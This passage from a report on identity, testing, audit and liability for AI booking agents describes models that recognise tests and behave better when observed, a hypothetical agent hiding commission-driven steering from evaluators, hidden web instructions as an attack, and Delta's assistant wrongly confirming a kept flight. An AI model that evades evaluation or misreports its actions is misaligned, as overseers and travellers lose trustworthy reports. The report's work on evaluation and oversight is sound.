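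The method can't show whether Lisa's terms expressed what she wanted. If she approves a hotel in Naples for up to $600, the permission covers both Naples in Italy and Naples in Florida. She could name the exact hotel, or insist on seeing the booking before the agent pays, but then she does more of the work she wanted the agent to do. Otsuka and colleagues list five gaps that no current technology or regulation closes, including how to check an agent's actions against its user's intent.

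### When the agent hires other agents

Lisa's agent may pass part of the job to other agents, such as one that specialises in hotels. The usual rule, as Otsuka and colleagues explain, is that each handover may narrow the permission but never widen it. If Lisa allowed her agent to book a flight and a hotel, it could let the hotel agent book the hotel but not change her account.

A rule that no agent may grant a wider permission than it holds doesn't by itself protect a spending limit. Suppose Lisa's agent has 40,000 miles to spend and gives three other agents permission to spend up to 40,000 each. None of the three permissions is wider than the original, but together they allow the agents to spend 120,000. Someone has to keep a running total. The airline can do this for miles because every booking goes through its system. For purchases at several shops, the card company is better placed to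 do it.

The airline also needs to know who took part in each handover. If the hotel agent's request looks as if it came from Lisa, nobody can later tell which company made a mistake. The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logging in, has proposed methods for an agent to act on a user's behalf without impersonating her. These methods rely on asking the user for approval through a separate channel, and Otsuka and colleagues think this can't keep up with autonomous agents. If agents made 200 requests while planning one trip and Lisa spent 15 seconds on each, she would need 50 minutes to approve them all, and she would probably stop reading them well before the end.

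### Identity binding and agent IDs

An agent can hold a valid key even if nobody knows whom to contact when it causes trouble. The agent isn't a legal entity, so a counterparty who wants compensation needs to find a person or company to claim it from. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes solving this with identity binding, which means checking the identity of a person or company and then linking it to an agent or to its actions. The paper compares this with car number plates, which connect a car to a driver through a register.

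Several parties may need to be on the register. If an employee uses an agent at work, Chan and colleagues suggest that the manager who reviews its actions and the company might each bear some responsibility. An insurer could also agree to take responsibility for part of what the agent does. For Lisa's flight, binding the agent to her helps prove that she is a party to the contract, and binding it to its operator lets the airline know whom to call if the software goes wrong.

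Some actions are easier to link to an agent than others. Chan and colleagues think linking every mouse click is probably infeasible, and ask whether it would be better to link groups of actions. A purchase is a natural group, since it already produces a record and somebody has to pay. Attaching a name to everything an agent writes would be less reliable, because people can strip the labels from a file.

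An agent ID identifies one instance of an agent, meaning a running copy with its own user, history, memory and tools. Lisa and her neighbour Tom may use the same product, but only Lisa's copy has read a web page with an attacker's hidden instructions. With an ID, the airline could block her copy and continue to serve Tom's. The ID could also carry the results of the identity check and any certificates about the agent's conduct.

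Existing technical labels identify agents poorly. An access token, the usual form of a digital permission, works with only one service, so it can't link a fraud at one shop to a fraud at another. An internet address can change, and several people may share one. Chan and colleagues add that an agent could split a harmful task among helpers it creates, and that IDs could link the helpers' actions to that agent.

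An agent's ID is only as secure as the key behind it. Otsuka and colleagues point out that people can run many copies of an agent at once, and that nobody can guarantee an instance is unique unless it is tied to particular hardware. If Lisa's agent and a stolen copy use the same key, the airline can't tell them apart.

Making agents show their IDs is also hard. Airlines deal with people and ordinary programs, which don't have agent IDs, so an agent can omit its ID and pretend to be a person with a browser. Chan and colleagues suggest giving agents a separate channel that is faster or allows more requests than the human site. Honest operators would then have a reason to identify their agents, though dishonest ones might still prefer the human site. The airline could also close the agent channel during an attack without shutting out human customers.

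### What is in use and what is still a draft

Nobody has yet combined all these parts. Otsuka and colleagues assessed the main standards in April 2026 and found none that covered an agent's identity from registration to retirement. The table gives some of their findings.

| System | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0, a common way to share limited access to an account | A user gave one program certain permissions | Chains of several agents |
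| SPIFFE, an identity system for running programs | Which trusted program is connecting | What the program is allowed to do |
| A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents | That nobody has altered an agent's signed details | Permissions and the user's consent |
| OpenID Foundation proposals | That an agent is acting for someone else | Approval at the speed agents work |
| Concept paper from NIST, the US standards institute | Five areas that need work | How to build anything |

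They judged only SPIFFE ready for full use, but it answers only part of the airline's first question. It can show that a request came from a known program on a known machine, but not what the program will do next. NIST's paper gives companies nothing to install, although the institute began a wider initiative on agent standards in February 2026.

A 2025 proposal, the Agent Name Service, would add a directory modelled on the one that turns web addresses into the locations of computers. Someone could look up an agent's name and find its certificate. If the agent presented a matching certificate, that would prove it controls the name, much as a padlock in a browser shows that a site controls its address. It would not prove that the agent is honest, since fraudulent websites have padlocks too.

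Payment companies have made more progress, perhaps because they already have customers' details and have to deal with fraud. In the live booking described at the start, Mastercard tied the customer's approval to the payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, records approval in signed documents called mandates. Lisa signs the final basket if she is present, or signs limits in advance if she won't be. A mandate is good evidence of what someone approved with Lisa's key, but it doesn't show that the person holding her phone was Lisa.

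Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol focuses more on the agent, which signs its requests so that a shop can check whether the signature belongs to an agent Visa recognises. A shop can learn more by using both kinds of check, but it then has to support both. Otsuka and colleagues found that companies selling agent identity products use incompatible credentials and rely on different authorities to vouch for them. Lisa's agent could therefore have credentials that one airline accepts but another doesn't recognise.

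### A known agent can still behave badly

In August 2026 a Delta customer, Colleen McCarthy, asked the airline's AI assistant to cancel her flight from New York to Los Angeles and keep her flight home. The assistant told her it had. View from the Wing's *Delta’s AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe* (2026) reports that the refund confirmation she posted listed both flights as cancelled and returned all 32,400 miles. Staff reportedly told her a new one-way ticket home would cost nearly twice as much.

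Delta could have answered every question about identity in this case, because it ran the assistant and the customer had an account with the airline. The blogger suspects that the return trip was a single ticket, and that the system cancelled the whole ticket when it should have reissued it. This is one passenger's account, and the cause is a guess. If the guess is right, a permission limited to the outbound flight could have helped, as long as the ticketing system checked it and refused to cancel anything else.

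Otsuka and colleagues caution more generally that a credential showing what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. A company that passed every identity check could still run an agent that steers its clients towards expensive hotels, though being identified makes it harder for the company to escape a bad record.

### How an AI service decides whom to trust

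AI services also have to deal with strangers. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to find security holes in a hospital's network. The person may work for the hospital or may want to break in and demand a ransom, and could type the same words in either case. If the service treats everyone who asks the same way, it either denies help to the people who protect the hospital or helps the attackers too.

One answer is verified access, in which the service gives sensitive capabilities only to people or organisations whose identity it has checked. In 2025, for example, OpenAI began to require an official identity document from organisations that wanted to build products on some of its advanced models. An identity document makes it harder for a customer to come back after a ban and gives the police a lead, though it can't reveal the customer's intentions.

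Identity checks also exclude honest people. Suppose 50,000 people apply for access and 50 of them plan an attack. If the check deters 80% of the attackers, 10 remain. If 5% of the honest applicants lack the right documents, it shuts out about 2,500 of them. Whether this is worth it depends mostly on what the other 40 attackers could have done with the model. The check would be much harder to justify for a tool that writes phishing emails, which criminals can write without it, than for one that can break into hospitals by itself.

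In the hospital case, the tester's identity matters less than whether the hospital has authorised the test, which is the same question the airline asked about Lisa's miles. A signed permission from the hospital could list the machines to test and expire at the end of the week. The service could then help a tester with those machines and refuse to help with any others.

Many services don't need a user's name, only some assurance that one person isn't running a thousand accounts. Steven Adler and colleagues described personhood credentials for this purpose in 2024. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who hasn't already received a credential. The applicant's phone stores a secret number. When she joins a website, the phone combines the number with the site's name to produce a code, and proves that the code comes from a valid credential without revealing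 the number.

A site gets the same code every time she visits, so it can refuse her a second account or keep her out after a ban. Another site gets a different code, and the two sites can't match their codes. Friedman and Resnick proposed a similar scheme for permanent names. Chan and colleagues note that an agent could also carry this kind of proof to show that a real person is responsible for it, without revealing who.

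People can lend or sell their credentials, though. If a credential sold for $20, a thousand false reviewers would cost $20,000, while a thousand reviews on the blockchain Base cost a few dollars. That would deter someone who wants to promote a cheap translation agent, but perhaps not someone who wants to swing an election. A site that accepts credentials from three issuers may also have to accept three accounts from the same person, unless the issuers compare their lists.

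### What the checks reveal about Lisa

If every business asked one central registry whether the permission Lisa gave her agent was valid, the registry's operator would learn which businesses she dealt with, even without seeing what her agent said to them. Within a month, the operator might see requests from a fertility clinic, a debt adviser and a divorce lawyer.

A fixed agent ID creates a similar problem even without a registry, because companies can share what they know about the agent. The airline could learn from a hotel that Lisa had already booked a room in Cancún and charge her more for the flight. Chan and colleagues also warn that if records of an agent's activity leaked, criminals could pick out valuable targets and plant hidden instructions on websites the agent often uses. Loss of anonymity can also put people in physical danger or keep them from reporting wrongdoing by their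 employer.

Some of this is avoidable. Lisa's agent can carry a signed note, valid for a day, confirming that its permission is still good. The airline checks the signature itself, so the registry gets no record of the flight. If the agent uses a different ID code at each site, the airline and the hotel can't match their records by ID. They may still match them by her name or card number, and the airline needs her name to book the flight. But Lisa could keep her agent anonymous while it compares fares, and give her name only to the airline she chooses.

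This kind of privacy makes reputation less useful. If an agent cheats 20 shops and shows each a different code, each shop knows of only one complaint. A possible compromise, similar to the medieval judge's record, is for the agent to prove that its operator isn't on a list of companies with unpaid judgments, without naming the operator. The shops would learn what they most need to know, but someone would still have to keep the list and decide who belongs on it.

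Another approach is to keep identities hidden until something goes wrong. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the identity behind an agent, much as internet providers can identify a customer in response to a criminal investigation. The crucial choice is who can obtain the identity and on what grounds. A company could unmask a critic by inventing a complaint if any complaint were enough, but few shops would pursue a $40 loss if they always needed a court order. The intermediary could also use the identity without revealing it, for example by forwarding the shop's $40 claim to Lisa and returning her payment to the shop.

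### Who may turn an agent away

Even an agent with perfect credentials needs the other party's consent. United's ban applies beyond its own website. According to Colhoun's *United Airlines Blocks Unauthorized Third-Party AI Bookings*, travel agencies can't use outside agents to book United flights for customers, and they need United's permission to use their own AI tools. The ban also covers browser extensions. Colhoun says United has reserved the right to cancel bookings that break the ban, which doesn't mean it will cancel all of them.

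Signed permissions would address some of United's objections by removing the need to share passwords and limiting unintended purchases. They wouldn't settle the airline's legal concern about check-in, when passengers have to confirm that their bags contain nothing dangerous. Lisa can authorise an agent to give that confirmation, but the agent hasn't seen what is in her suitcase. The airline could ask her to confirm it herself on her phone.

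Credentials could also help airlines manage the cost of flight searches, a problem the aviation analyst Henry Harteveldt raised in CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. An airline could limit or charge for searches if it knew which operator was making them. But credentials won't persuade United to accept another middleman.

Delta has chosen to watch first. Bastian says the airline answers agents looking for fares and will let Lisa do only what it knows she wants to do. His example was checking in, the step that worries United, though he didn't make clear whether an agent could complete it for her. Southwest lets people search its flights in ChatGPT but sends them to its own website to pay, which avoids most of the identity problem because the customer makes the payment herself. The three airlines are preparing for business that hardly exists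 yet. Bastian called the number of agents modest, and Travel Noire cites a report that United has detected relatively few bookings by agents.

Courts in the United States haven't settled how far a platform may go in blocking outside services that its users have authorized. In a 2016 case about Facebook, the federal appeals court for the western states held that a platform could bar an outside company even when users had willingly shared their passwords with that company. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes Amazon's November 2025 lawsuit against Perplexity, which raises the question for AI agents. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders.

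Amazon complained that requests from Perplexity's agent Comet looked like an ordinary browser's and that Perplexity had ignored several demands to stop. Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026) reports that a judge barred the tool in March 2026, but the order never took effect and the appeals court overturned it on August 4. The court called the agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes". In its view, the user accessed Amazon, partly because Comet's instructions passed through her device and Perplexity's servers didn't connect directly to Amazon's.

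A court might therefore treat an agent that runs entirely on its operator's servers differently, even if the customer had given the same consent. The ruling also concerns only what counts as "access" under computer-crime law. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Amazon can still try to enforce its terms of service or sue on other grounds.

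The appeals court left its decision in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case continues in the lower court, where by December 1 a judge had narrowed Amazon's amended complaint but allowed its claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

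Amazon says Comet is a security risk. Perplexity says Amazon objects because agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on Amazon's site, in a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Mozilla and the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) took Perplexity's side in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). Both companies may be right, because an agent that hides among human visitors makes fraud harder to spot, and a shop that sells advertising loses money when nobody looks at its ads.

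Amazon's security argument would be weaker if the company turned away an agent that identified itself and carried a customer's signed permission, especially if it let its own shopping assistant do the same things. The *AI AGENT Act* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), a draft US bill, would let the Federal Trade Commission require a large platform with its own consumer agent to give rival agents equivalent access. The commission could also authorise independent bodies to vet agents in advance, so that a platform wouldn't be the only judge of which rivals are safe.

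### Who should run the identity system

Governments are the natural source of legal identities, and courts already accept their documents. The European Union requires its members to provide digital identity wallets, although Otsuka and colleagues point out that the wallets are for citizens, not agents. China's draft rules on virtual humans would ban bypassing identity checks. A state can require companies to accept its credentials, which protects small operators from exclusion by platforms. But it can also use a registry to watch its critics, or cancel their credentials to cut them off from services. Travellers also often deal with companies in countries that don't recognise their home government's system.

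Large platforms could move faster. Chan and colleagues observe that people already use Google accounts to log in to many other companies' sites, and identity binding could extend this. A platform can also detect a hijacked account and freeze it within minutes. But if the platform makes a mistake and a person loses her account, she may lose access to her agent, her email and many other services at once. A platform that sells its own agent also has a reason to make identity checks harder for its competitors.

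Decentralised systems such as ERC-8004 avoid dependence on one owner, who might shut out a competitor's agent. However, the ledger shows only that an account registered the agent, not who controls the account. Anyone can also read its entries for as long as the ledger exists. If Lisa loses her key, there may be nobody who can restore her identity.

Using several registries would keep any one of them from seeing everything or shutting someone out completely, but it would also give criminals more places to attack. If an airline accepted credentials from 50 issuers, and each had an independent 1% chance of vouching for an impostor in a given year, the chance of at least one failure that year would be about 39%. The web had this problem in 2011, when hackers broke into DigiNotar, a small Dutch company that vouched for websites, and obtained a false certificate for Google.

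An airline can reduce the risk by trusting each issuer only for what that issuer can know. Lisa's bank could confirm who she is, a company register could confirm who operates the agent, and the airline could issue the permission to spend her miles. An impostor who fooled the company register would still need Lisa's approval. Her bank also would not need to know that she was going to Cancún.

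## How can claims about an AI's behaviour be checked?

An airline that knows which company runs an agent still needs to find out how the agent behaves, as does a traveller about to give it her payment card. Most developers publish little that would help them. The AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 prominent agents by researchers at Cambridge, MIT and other universities, found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 agents, and no third-party testing for 23. Only four had their own system card, a document in which the developer describes a system's abilities, tests and risks.

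Many developers document the model but say little about the agent they have built on it. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* quotes a complaint that such developers "tick the AI safety box". The agent needs its own tests because it has tools that the model lacks. For example, an agent that confuses two cities called Naples could buy a non-refundable room in the wrong one, which a model that only answers questions can't do.

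The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* explains how the researchers compiled the survey. They started with 95 candidate agents and kept 30 that could act with little supervision, were open to the public and were not limited to one field. Each agent also had to attract wide interest or come from an important developer. Seven experts looked up 45 items of information about each agent. Each expert took particular items for all 30 agents, which helped keep the standard consistent, and at least one other person reviewed every entry. They found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 items. These gaps mostly concerned safety and how agents deal with websites and other systems.

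*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which reports a survey of AI agents, concludes that most developers share little about safety. The researchers ran no experiments, so a blank entry means that they found nothing public, not that nobody had tested the agent. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% had replied by publication, and only four replies had much substance. The survey covers information up to December 31, 2025, and some developers may have published more since. It left out agents for a single field such as travel, and a small firm's booking agent probably comes with even less documentation.

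### What a clean test can prove

An outside evaluator can put one agent through thousands of dealings and check how each turned out, which no single user can do. Suppose a booking agent gets through 3,000 independent test conversations without a serious mistake. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean run would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰.

If an evaluator runs 3,000 test conversations and finds no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that the agent fails less than about once in 1,000 conversations. An agent that failed at that rate would have about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000, and a worse agent would have an even smaller chance. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number of tests, if none fail. A single failure in the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 1 in 630.

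For a service with 100 million conversations a day, a failure rate just under 1 in 1,000 would still mean almost 100,000 failures daily. The limit of 1 in 1,000 also holds only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose the agent picks the wrong city in a fifth of bookings where two cities share a name, and 2% of real bookings involve such cities. It then fails once in 250 bookings. If the evaluator's script includes no such cities, the agent can pass all 3,000 tests even though its real failure rate is four times the limit.

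The tests also have to be independent. An evaluator might produce 3,000 conversations by rewording 100 situations 30 times each. If the rewording never changes whether the agent fails, she has only 100 results, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 1 in 33. She also has to recognise failures. If she ran 3,000 independent tests but missed half the agent's mistakes, as she easily might with tax advice, the limit would double from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500.

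A developer can also make test results less reliable by choosing which ones to publish. An agent that fails on average once in 1,000 conversations has a 5% chance of completing a test of about 3,000 conversations without a failure. If the developer submits ten equally faulty versions for testing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. An evaluator can prevent this by announcing the tests in advance and publishing every result.

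Evaluators often look for faults instead of imitating ordinary use. They may hide instructions in a hotel's web page to see whether the agent obeys them. If it obeys even once, the evaluator has shown that the attack can work. Passing the test is much less conclusive, because an attacker may try something the evaluator didn't think of. An attack's success rate in testing, such as three attempts in ten, also doesn't show how often a traveller will encounter it.

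### Models that recognise a test

Over the past two years, developers and outside evaluators have reported that advanced models sometimes recognise a test and may mention it in their written reasoning. Some behave better when they recognise one. Researchers have found that some models misbehave more after an intervention that makes them less likely to identify a test. It is hard to say how much this distorts published results, because a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

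An agent that recognises tests can hide occasional misconduct even from a large one. Suppose an agent steers one real booking in 100 towards a hotel that pays its operator a commission, but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99% of tests, only about 30 of 3,000 test conversations show its normal conduct. It would then have about a 74% chance of a clean record, from which the evaluator would conclude that it fails less than once in 1,000 times. More tests of the same kind would help only slowly, since the agent would recognise 99 out of every 100.

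Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by using ordinary customer accounts, realistic names and tasks copied from real requests. They can also examine real conversations, as Sharma and colleagues did with Claude.ai. This avoids the problem of artificial tests, but evaluators need access that only the company can give, and users' privacy must be protected. Evaluators also find some failures only after they have affected someone, so examining real conversations can't replace testing before release.

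### What a certificate covers

A certificate shows that someone has compared a system, or the company behind it, with a written standard. The AI Agent Index found that developers more often had certificates for general business standards, such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, than safety frameworks designed for agents. Both standards deal mainly with how a company protects information. They may reassure a traveller that the operator stores her passport number safely, but the same operator could still run an agent that hides the cheapest fare from her.

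A traveller can learn more from a standard for the agent's conduct. It might require an agent to show every fare it found or to ask before making a non-refundable purchase. Someone still has to write such a standard, and it can't cover everything a general-purpose agent might do.

Certificates also go out of date quickly. GPT-4o had five major updates in under a year. At that pace, a version tested on its first day would be replaced after about ten weeks, but a yearly certificate would stay valid for another 42. An operator could have the system retested after every important change, but someone would have to decide which changes are important, and OpenAI misjudged the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

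### Proof of what ran

Attestation can show whether the system in use is the one an evaluator tested. An attestation is a signed statement about a system that others can check, and it can be made using secure hardware.

1. The evaluator tests one version of an agent and publishes its fingerprint, a short code that a standard formula calculates from the software. If anyone changes even one character of the software, the formula gives a different code.

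2. The operator loads the software into a protected part of a processor, which calculates the fingerprint again.

3. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret key that it received from its manufacturer.

4. The traveller's phone or the airline's computer checks the signature and compares the two fingerprints.

An attestation would have been useful to Claude Code customers during the weeks of complaints if its fingerprint had covered the whole product. A fingerprint of the model's weights alone would have matched throughout, so an attestation has to include the instructions and settings too.

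A cryptographic proof can do a similar job without special hardware. The operator publishes a code that commits it to one model, and can then prove, without revealing the weights, that this model produced a given answer from a given input. But producing the proof takes far more computation than producing the answer, so for large models the method is better suited to occasional checks than to every conversation.

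Neither method can show that a system behaves well. If an operator has instructed its agent to favour hotels that pay a commission, a valid attestation proves only that this particular agent handled the booking. The agent may also read a malicious web page written after the evaluator tested the agent. The hardware is also vulnerable, since researchers with physical access to machines have extracted secret keys from protected processors.

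Attestation also makes mistakes harder to fix. When an operator repairs a security hole, the fingerprint changes and no longer matches the certificate. The operator must then either leave the hole open until a new test is done or run a safer version that nobody has certified. A short grace period for urgent repairs would help, although an operator could also use it to introduce other changes.

### Pooling what separate users saw

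Collecting incident reports in one place can reveal a pattern in failures that individually look like bad luck. Suppose 200 travel firms use the same model, and each hears about two bookings in the wrong city every year. A firm may blame its customers' typing. An office that receives all 400 reports could notice that most involve cities that share a name with another city, and warn every firm.

Four hundred reports don't show how common the fault is, though. They could come from 400,000 bookings or 400 million, and most people who get a booking for the wrong city may never report it. To compare two agents, the office would also need to know how much people use each one and how hard each operator looks for failures.

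The University of Cambridge reports that developers or others had published known security incidents or concerns for only five of the 30 agents in the Index. The other 25 may have had fewer problems, or less may have been published about them. If the aim is to find and repair faults, a reporting office can encourage companies to be open by keeping their names secret. But customers then can't tell which company had the most incidents, so the reports don't affect any company's reputation.

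### When the polluter hires the auditor

An auditor may have the necessary skill and access and still give a false report because the company it audits is also its customer. The Indian state of Gujarat had this problem when it required plants with a high potential for pollution to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) found that the auditors reported 7% of plants as exceeding the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements put the figure at 59%.

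The researchers and the regulator then chose about half of 473 plants at random and changed how they were audited. They assigned each of these plants an auditor instead of letting it choose one, and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. Most of the changes began together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

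The same remedies could work for AI, but judging an agent's conduct is harder than measuring smoke. Inspectors can repeat a measurement at the same chimney, whereas two competent evaluators may disagree about whether an answer was harmful. Random assignment also needs enough qualified auditors, and few organisations may have the skill and security to examine the most advanced models. An insurer that would have to pay for an agent's mistakes has a stronger reason to be strict than an auditor who wants to be hired again.

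### The rules in December 2026

Governments have begun to require some of these checks, though several of the new duties start only in 2028 or 2029.

| Rule | Who checks | What the public must be able to see | What can follow a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | An auditor whom the developer hires | A summary and a redacted copy of the audit report | A fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
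| California AB 1405 (registration from 2029) | Auditors on a state register | Details of the auditors and their methods, but not their findings | An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models (enforceable since August 2026) | The developer; the European Commission can also run its own evaluation | A summary of the training data | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can also have a model withdrawn |
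| White House accord (voluntary) | An internal team, an outside auditor and a committee of the board | Nothing | No legal penalty |

Illinois was the first state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the requirement to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor checks whether the company has followed its framework, not whether the model is safe. A developer that promises little has less to violate, although the law lists ten subjects the framework must cover.

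The auditor may see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the developer can forbid it to copy them or take notes. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules don't remove the incentive that Gujarat's auditors had. If an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the work for four more years, a harsh report could cost it $8 million even if nothing in the contract is improper. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers or violations to the authorities, which gives the auditor some support from inside the company.

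Developers will also have to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition covers only three kinds of incident. The first is actual harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The second is any death or injury from a loss of control or from unauthorised access to a model's weights. The third is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

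The break-in at Hugging Face apparently caused no injuries and no damage on that scale, so whether OpenAI would have had to report it under this law would depend largely on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The mistake over Naples isn't close to the threshold, and a small travel firm that builds its agent on another company's model isn't covered. The state will keep the incident reports confidential and, starting by January 2029, publish a yearly summary without company names. The maximum fine for a first violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest companies the law covers, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

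From January 2029, California law will require auditors to register before they audit the controls an AI company needs to comply with state law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor can't assess its own earlier work for a client, and must disclose anything it was unable to examine. It gives its report to the company it audited, and the law doesn't require either of them to publish it. Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct, but they may struggle to spot it without seeing the audit.

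One safeguard became weaker as the bill went through the legislature. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars the people doing an audit from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on it, so an auditor can give a client a favourable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit is over.

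The journalist Ramos reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed a companion law, SB 813, on the same day. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee, written before the bill passed, describes a new commission that would set standards for these audits. One set would test whether a system meets California law, and a more demanding set would recognise systems that go well beyond it. The second set could help careful developers stand out if customers hear about the results.

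The European Union relies more on developers' own tests. Under its AI Act, developers whose models pose a "systemic risk" have to evaluate them, including by simulating attacks, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. It also defines serious incidents more broadly than Illinois does, counting serious harm to one person's health. The Act doesn't require a yearly outside audit, but the Commission can demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. A voluntary code of practice also asks developers to use outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

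President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on September 29, 2026. It is a single page of voluntary commitments, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company commits to monitor its models, check its own controls and have an independent auditor or evaluator assess them, according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A board committee then receives the findings and sees that the company fixes any problems. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could pass very different audits.

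At a meeting on December 3, the signatories agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also aim to have the board committees meet by January 31.

An order that Trump signed in June allows US officials to vet the most advanced AI systems for national-security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees (Newsday, 2026). In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish the framework for these reviews. Without the framework, outsiders who hear that a model has passed can't tell what the government tested or what would have made it fail.

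## What can a stranger do when an AI causes a loss?

Even an agent that has passed every test will occasionally book the wrong city. A traveller can accept that risk without knowing anything about the company behind the agent if she is sure to get her money back. Suppose the agent makes a $600 mistake in one booking out of 300, an average loss of $2 per booking. If travellers recover every loss in full, the mistakes only inconvenience them. If they recover one loss in four, they still lose an average of $1.50 per booking.

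Visa and OpenAI have announced that they will build agents that shop for people. Schneier and Sanders (2026) ask in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* whether Visa will take responsibility when an agent buys something the customer doesn't want, and why anyone would trust the system if Visa won't.

### When carelessness pays

Having to compensate customers also gives a company a reason to be careful, but only if

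chance of having to pay × payment > gain from carelessness.

Suppose a travel firm could prevent wrong-city bookings by having its AI agent show customers a map before paying. The map would cost the firm $20,000 a year in extra work and lost sales. Without it, 1,000 customers a year lose $600 each, or $600,000 in total. If only 2% of them claim successfully, the firm pays out $12,000, so it saves $8,000 by leaving out the map. The map would save the firm money only if more than 33 customers claimed successfully, or if a court awarded each of the 20 claimants more than $1,000.

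Few people claim small losses because it takes so much effort. In November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket. Moffatt had a screenshot, and within three months the airline admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading but still didn't pay the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, 15 months after the first booking. Interest and a C$125 fee brought the total to C$812.02.

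Suppose another passenger has a 60% chance of winning such a case. She pays the same fee, which she gets back if she wins, and spends ten hours on the claim, which she values at C$30 an hour. If she lost an amount L, she can expect to gain

0.6(L + 125) − 125 − 300 = 0.6L − 350.

A claim is worth making only if the passenger lost more than about C$583. Moffatt's loss was just above that.

A collective action spreads the cost of suing over many people. If it costs $150,000 to sue on behalf of all 1,000 travellers, with a 60% chance of recovering their $600,000, the case is worth bringing. The firm's expected payment then rises from $12,000 to $360,000, which makes the map well worth its price. Ireland has allowed approved organisations to bring such cases for consumers since April 2024, but Mondaq's *Navigating the Evolving Product Liability Landscape* points out that Irish law generally bars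 outsiders from funding lawsuits, so an organisation may struggle to pay for one.

A regulator doesn't need to find claimants, and it can seek a penalty much larger than any one customer's loss. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from OpenAI. At that rate, 1,000 wrong bookings would cost the travel firm $2.5 million, and even a 1% chance of paying that would justify the map. But someone still has to notice the losses, and the freelancer who overpays her taxes never notices hers.

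### Who pays for a room in the wrong Naples

Suppose Lisa tells her agent to book a hotel in Naples, Italy, and it pays $600 for a non-refundable room in Naples, Florida. The loss could fall on Lisa, the agent's operator, the developer of its model, the hotel or the card company.

The hotel has a strong case for keeping the money, since it received a valid booking and held the room. Hadfield and Koh explain that under ordinary agency law, a principal is responsible for what her agent does within the authority it has or appears to have. These rules were written for human agents, but a court that saw the software as merely Lisa's tool would probably reach the same result.

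She would have a better argument if the agent had spent $900 and the hotel could see that her signed permission stopped at $600. But she could lose it by using the room, because US law may treat a principal who knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised act as having authorised it, according to FKKS's *Agentic AI Part II*.

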